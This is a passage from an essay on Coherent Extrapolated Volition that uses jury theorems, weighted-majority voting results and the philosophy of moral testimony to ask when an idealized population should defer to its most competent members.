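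Some reasons to extrapolate everyone don't depend on levelling. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting point. Arbital gives the example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, and both would reject a figure halfway between, but they could agree on a method for the AI to find the answer. Similarly, people who disagree about who is wise might all accept a procedure that includes everyone, even if they expected to remain very unequal.

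Starting with everyone also keeps more options open, because the whole population could vote to hand decisions to a few people, but a small group in charge might never vote to include the rest.

### What deference requires

Suppose Ada correctly answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions of a certain kind, and Leo correctly answers 60 percent. Writers on voting call a person's probability of answering correctly their competence. Leo has a reason to adopt Ada's answers, but it is easily undermined.

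First, Ada has to be more competent on the specific question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who are usually right may still be usually wrong about some narrow class of cases, such as trials in which a witness seems honest but is lying. Leo could then learn little from Ada's general record about whether to trust her.

Leo also has to recognize that Ada is the better judge. If they are predicting whether the price of gold will rise tomorrow, he can check her record. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, suggest that where no record exists, a group could combine its members' ratings of one another. But people who judge badly also tend to rate badly. In *Towards Group Learning* (2022), a judge of competence *p*ⱼ rates an expert of competence *p*ₑ at

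*p*ⱼ*p*ₑ + (1 − *p*ⱼ)(1 − *p*ₑ)

This is how often the two would agree if their errors were independent. Leo would rate Ada at 0.58, because both are right 54 percent of the time and both are wrong 4 percent of the time. He would rate someone no better than himself at 0.52, only slightly below Ada. He would rate himself at 1 by the same test, since he always agrees with himself.

Idealization might not make this much easier. If it raised Ada to 0.99 and everyone else to 0.96, Leo would rate her at 0.95 and his equals at 0.92. Everyone would look reliable, but he would still need to compare answers on about as many questions as before to tell Ada from the others.

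Even a group that knows who its expert is may not follow the expert's advice. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, AI teams kept compromising with their experts even though the researchers had optimized the instructions to encourage deference.

Leo and Ada must also want sufficiently similar things. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), by the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, assumes that people have "identical objectives" and differ only in their ability to see what would achieve them. One of its examples is a firm run by the heads of production, marketing and personnel. If the three heads have different aims, the ablest may give excellent advice that serves the wrong aim.

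Suppose Ada answers according to her own aims, and on a share *c* of questions the right answer for her is the wrong one for Leo. Her advice is then right for him with probability 0.9(1 − *c*) + 0.1*c*, which exceeds his own 0.6 only if *c* is below 37.5 percent. If their competences were 0.99 and 0.96, *c* would have to be below about 3 percent. As people became abler and more equal, their values would have to match more closely before it made sense to defer.

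Finally, the gain has to be worth the loss of Leo's own judgment. Yudkowsky says he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match CEV's, because he needs to make his own decisions "so that someday I can grow up and vote". He is talking about present people and the AI, but improved people might feel the same about an abler neighbour. Deferring to Ada would save Leo 30 errors in a hundred questions before the improvement, but only three after it. He might think that too small a gain to justify giving up thinking for himself, unless each error was a catastrophe.

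### How much an abler person's vote should count

A group has more choices than an individual, because it can give its ablest member extra weight without handing over the decision entirely. Suppose a group shares the same aims, its members err independently, and both answers to a question are equally likely at the start. When Ada says yes, the odds in favour of yes rise from 1 to 9, because she is nine times as likely to say yes when it is correct as when it is wrong. When Leo says no, the odds fall by a factor of 1.5. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds, so the most accurate rule gives a person of competence *p* a vote with weight

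log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

and chooses the answer with the greater total. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in 1982, and Shapley and Grofman cite an earlier proof by Shapley. A person's weight depends only on their own competence, but how much influence it gives them depends on everyone else's weight.

Shapley and Grofman give an example with three people whose competences are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The best rule is to let the third decide alone. If the first improves to 0.65, a simple majority becomes best, although the third is still the most competent. The best rule can also lie between these two. With two people at 0.9 and three at 0.6, the best rule is to follow the abler two when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't. This rule is right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for one of the abler people alone and 87.7 percent for a simple majority.

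Suppose Ada has four colleagues, all as competent as Leo. With natural logarithms, her vote weighs 2.20 and each of theirs 0.41, so their four votes together weigh only 1.62. She should decide alone, even when they all disagree with her, because in those cases she is still right 64 percent of the time. She gets 90 percent of questions right, while a simple majority of the five would get about 79 percent.

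If idealization cuts everyone's error rate to a tenth, Ada's competence rises to 0.99 and her colleagues' to 0.96. She still makes a quarter as many errors as each of them. But her vote now weighs 4.60 and each of theirs 3.18, so any three people outweigh the other two, which makes a simple majority the best rule. The majority would be wrong about once in 3,000 questions, compared with once in 100 for Ada alone.

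So the reason to let Ada rule can disappear even though the ratio of error rates hasn't changed. It can also disappear if the gap stays the same on the Rasch scale, where an equal push adds the same amount to everyone's log-odds of being right. If the push multiplied everyone's odds by a little over 1.2, Ada's four colleagues could overrule her when they all agreed, though their competence would have risen only to about 0.65 and hers to 0.92. If it multiplied everyone's odds by more than 4, a simple majority would be best. But if Leo had to choose between his own judgment and Ada's, he would always do better to take hers.

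Larger groups need their experts even less. If errors are independent, a simple majority of about forty people, each with a 0.6 chance of being right, is as accurate as Ada, whose chance is 0.9. Shapley and Grofman note that in large groups a simple majority may be close to the best rule. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) sets out when the best rule is a simple majority, the "elitist expert rule" or something in between.

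These results depend on how hard the questions are. If the improved population faced problems hard enough to bring Ada back to 0.9 and the others to 0.6, a group of five should again let her decide. The original result also assumes that everyone's true competence is known, but the group has to estimate it, a problem that *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) studies. The group should also require a larger weighted majority for an answer that is less likely to be correct beforehand, or that would be worse to choose by mistake. Shapley and Grofman mention constitutional amendments as a case where people might want this protection.

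### When people make the same mistakes

Ada's four colleagues overruled her because each supplied a separate judgment. If they always made the same mistakes, consulting all four would be no better than consulting one. Shapley and Grofman recommend treating people whose judgments are closely related as a bloc with a single competence. Here the bloc would have competence 0.96 and weight 3.18, so Ada, whose weight is 4.60, would outvote it.

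| Competence and errors | Ada alone | Simple majority | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, independent | 90% | 79% | Ada decides |
| 0.99 and 0.96, independent | 99% | 99.97% | Simple majority |
| 0.99 and 0.96, the other four err together | 99% | 96% | Ada decides |

Even when the four share a single judgment on only some questions and judge independently on the rest, letting Ada decide everything is more accurate than a simple majority if they share a judgment on more than about 24 percent of questions. At 25 percent, a still more accurate rule would be to follow Ada when all four colleagues disagree with her but to follow the colleagues when only three do, since a split among the four would show that they had judged independently.

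Three opponents can be more convincing than four. Shapley and Grofman give a starker example, in which one of three advisers is certain to be wrong but nobody knows which. The other two are each fairly likely to be right, independently of one another. If all three agree, they must all be wrong. The example is contrived, but it shows that unanimity is weak evidence unless we know how people reached their opinions.

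People in an extrapolated population could make the same mistakes for several reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that shared evidence, concepts and methods usually make people's judgments correlated, even if they vote in secret and never influence one another. CEV would give everyone the same knowledge and have them grow up together, which could leave them with more evidence, concepts and methods in common. Idealization might also correct individual mistakes more easily than it corrects an assumption that nobody thinks to question.

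Shared evidence doesn't necessarily favour the expert, though. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, which would mislead even an ideal observer. If the first ten jurors wrongly convict, the eleventh probably will too, since they all saw the same hair. In their model, jurors interpret the evidence independently, and each is more likely than not to interpret it as the ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches but never exceeds the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

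Suppose the evidence is misleading in 5 percent of cases, and the competences of 0.99 and 0.96 describe how often people interpret it correctly. If they interpret it independently, Ada reaches the truth about 94.1 percent of the time and a majority of the five about 95.0 percent. Neither can do much about the misleading cases, but the majority is still slightly better at interpreting the rest. Shared knowledge would therefore limit the population's reliability but would not give anyone a new reason to defer.

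Deferring to the abler person is again defensible when everyone else shares a fault of interpretation that she has escaped. Perhaps everyone but Ada has learned to reason about institutions from examples that leave out a rare kind of collapse. More votes would then repeat the same mistake, and Ada might be the only one to notice it. Lundberg (2017) similarly argues that it would be premature to call expertise in general overrated, because even an infinitely large group may fail if the dependence between people's judgments can take any form. Majorities do remain reliable under many kinds of dependence, such as when the average correlation between judgments falls to zero as the group grows.

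This is also when Ada is hardest to recognize. If people rate one another by how often they agree, someone who sees through a common mistake will be rated low on exactly the questions where the others need help. They could look at her record on questions with checkable answers, but that record might not show whether she is right about a question they can't check. Alexander du Toit's defence of continental drift looked mistaken to most geophysicists, and so did many theories that really were mistaken.

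This also weakens the proposal to extrapolate only Nobel laureates. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* counts the laureates' relative homogeneity as an advantage because their wishes would conflict less. But people with similar training and ideas probably make similar mistakes, so a thousand laureates might contribute far fewer than a thousand independent judgments. Agreement among a more varied population would be better evidence, though harder to reach.

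### Deferring to equals

People can also have good reasons to defer when nobody is more capable overall, as Iris and Nora did once they had specialized in different subjects.

AI models with different training sometimes show a less regular version of this pattern. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* identified the best-performing model separately for each benchmark problem. The best model changed from problem to problem, and weaker models sometimes succeeded where stronger ones failed. A team that always followed the model with the highest average score would have missed those answers. Improved people might likewise want to choose an adviser for each question instead of appointing a permanent ruler.

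In another test in the same study, the models had to choose a student body president. The information all the models shared pointed to the wrong candidate, and they could identify the right one only by combining it with facts that the researchers had given to individual models. In one version, each model had the hidden facts about a different candidate, so each could give the others information they lacked. Sharing all knowledge would remove this reason to defer.

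Equals might also defer to one another to save effort. Suppose ten people, each with competence 0.96, face ten questions that each take a month to study. Studying every question would take each person ten months. If each studied one question and accepted the others' answers on the rest, they would each spend one month and still be right 96 percent of the time. They could also assign five people to each question and follow the majority. Each person would then spend five months and, if their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 99.94 percent of the time.

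People could take turns or draw lots for the questions, so this division of labour doesn't require anyone to be superior. But it would be worthwhile only if thinking took time that people wanted for something else. If the AI could extrapolate everyone's full consideration of every question without using time or other resources, it wouldn't need to let some people think on behalf of others.

### Moral questions

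The voting formula assumes that a question has a correct answer. Where there may be none, Shapley and Grofman suggest counting an answer as correct if an infinitely large population would choose it by majority vote. This would make the formula usable for moral questions, but competence would then mean skill at matching the majority. Atkins's rare visionary, whose better vision nobody else shares, would count as incompetent by definition.

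If moral questions have correct answers that don't depend on majorities, the formula applies to them too. Many philosophers nevertheless find moral deference strange. In 2009, Sarah McGrath discussed what she called pure moral deference, which means accepting someone's moral view without relying on them for any other facts. It seems normal to ask a chemist whether a substance is poisonous, but odd to know everything about how farms treat animals and believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend says so. McGrath thinks this is a puzzle for people who believe in objective moral facts, since they seem to have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

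Her puzzle applies especially strongly to CEV. Someone who takes moral advice today may be relying on the adviser's knowledge of the facts. If everyone knew all the facts the AI knew, they would no longer have this reason to defer, and any moral deference that remained would be close to pure.

Alison Hills, also writing in 2009, argued that moral testimony can give people knowledge without giving them moral understanding. A person who understands why eating meat is wrong can explain the reasons, apply them to a new case and act on them. Someone who has only been told the answer may be unable to do any of this, even if the adviser is perfectly reliable. Hills thinks people have strong reasons to seek understanding and to use it. On her view, an improved population should usually prefer to hear Ada's reasons, particularly if its members have become able to follow them.

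Later writers have defended moral deference. Paulina Sliwa argued in 2012 that people often ask for moral advice, and that this can be sensible when they suspect self-interest or emotion has distorted their judgment. David Enoch argued in 2014 that deferring to a more reliable judge can be the right way to reduce the risk of wronging other people. Someone who insists on working out the answer themselves, and so makes a harmful mistake more likely, puts their own understanding ahead of the people they might harm.

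Enoch's argument seems strong when a decision is urgent or affects people who have no say in it, such as future generations. Hills's concern is more persuasive when there is time to explain, and CEV could give people plenty of it. Enoch and Hills could both accept a population that first tried to understand its ablest members' arguments and deferred only on matters that remained too difficult.

Improved people would still have to decide who their moral experts were. McGrath argued in 2011 that we can't check a moral adviser's record as we check a weather forecaster's, because we have no independent access to the moral facts. People could look for consistency, impartiality and skill in spotting bad arguments, but two advisers could have all these qualities and still disagree about whether wild animals' suffering matters as much as human suffering. To choose between them, the improved people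 would have to use some of the moral judgment they proposed to hand over. Yudkowsky noticed the same difficulty when he said that a majority would first have to decide what counted as wisdom and kindness.
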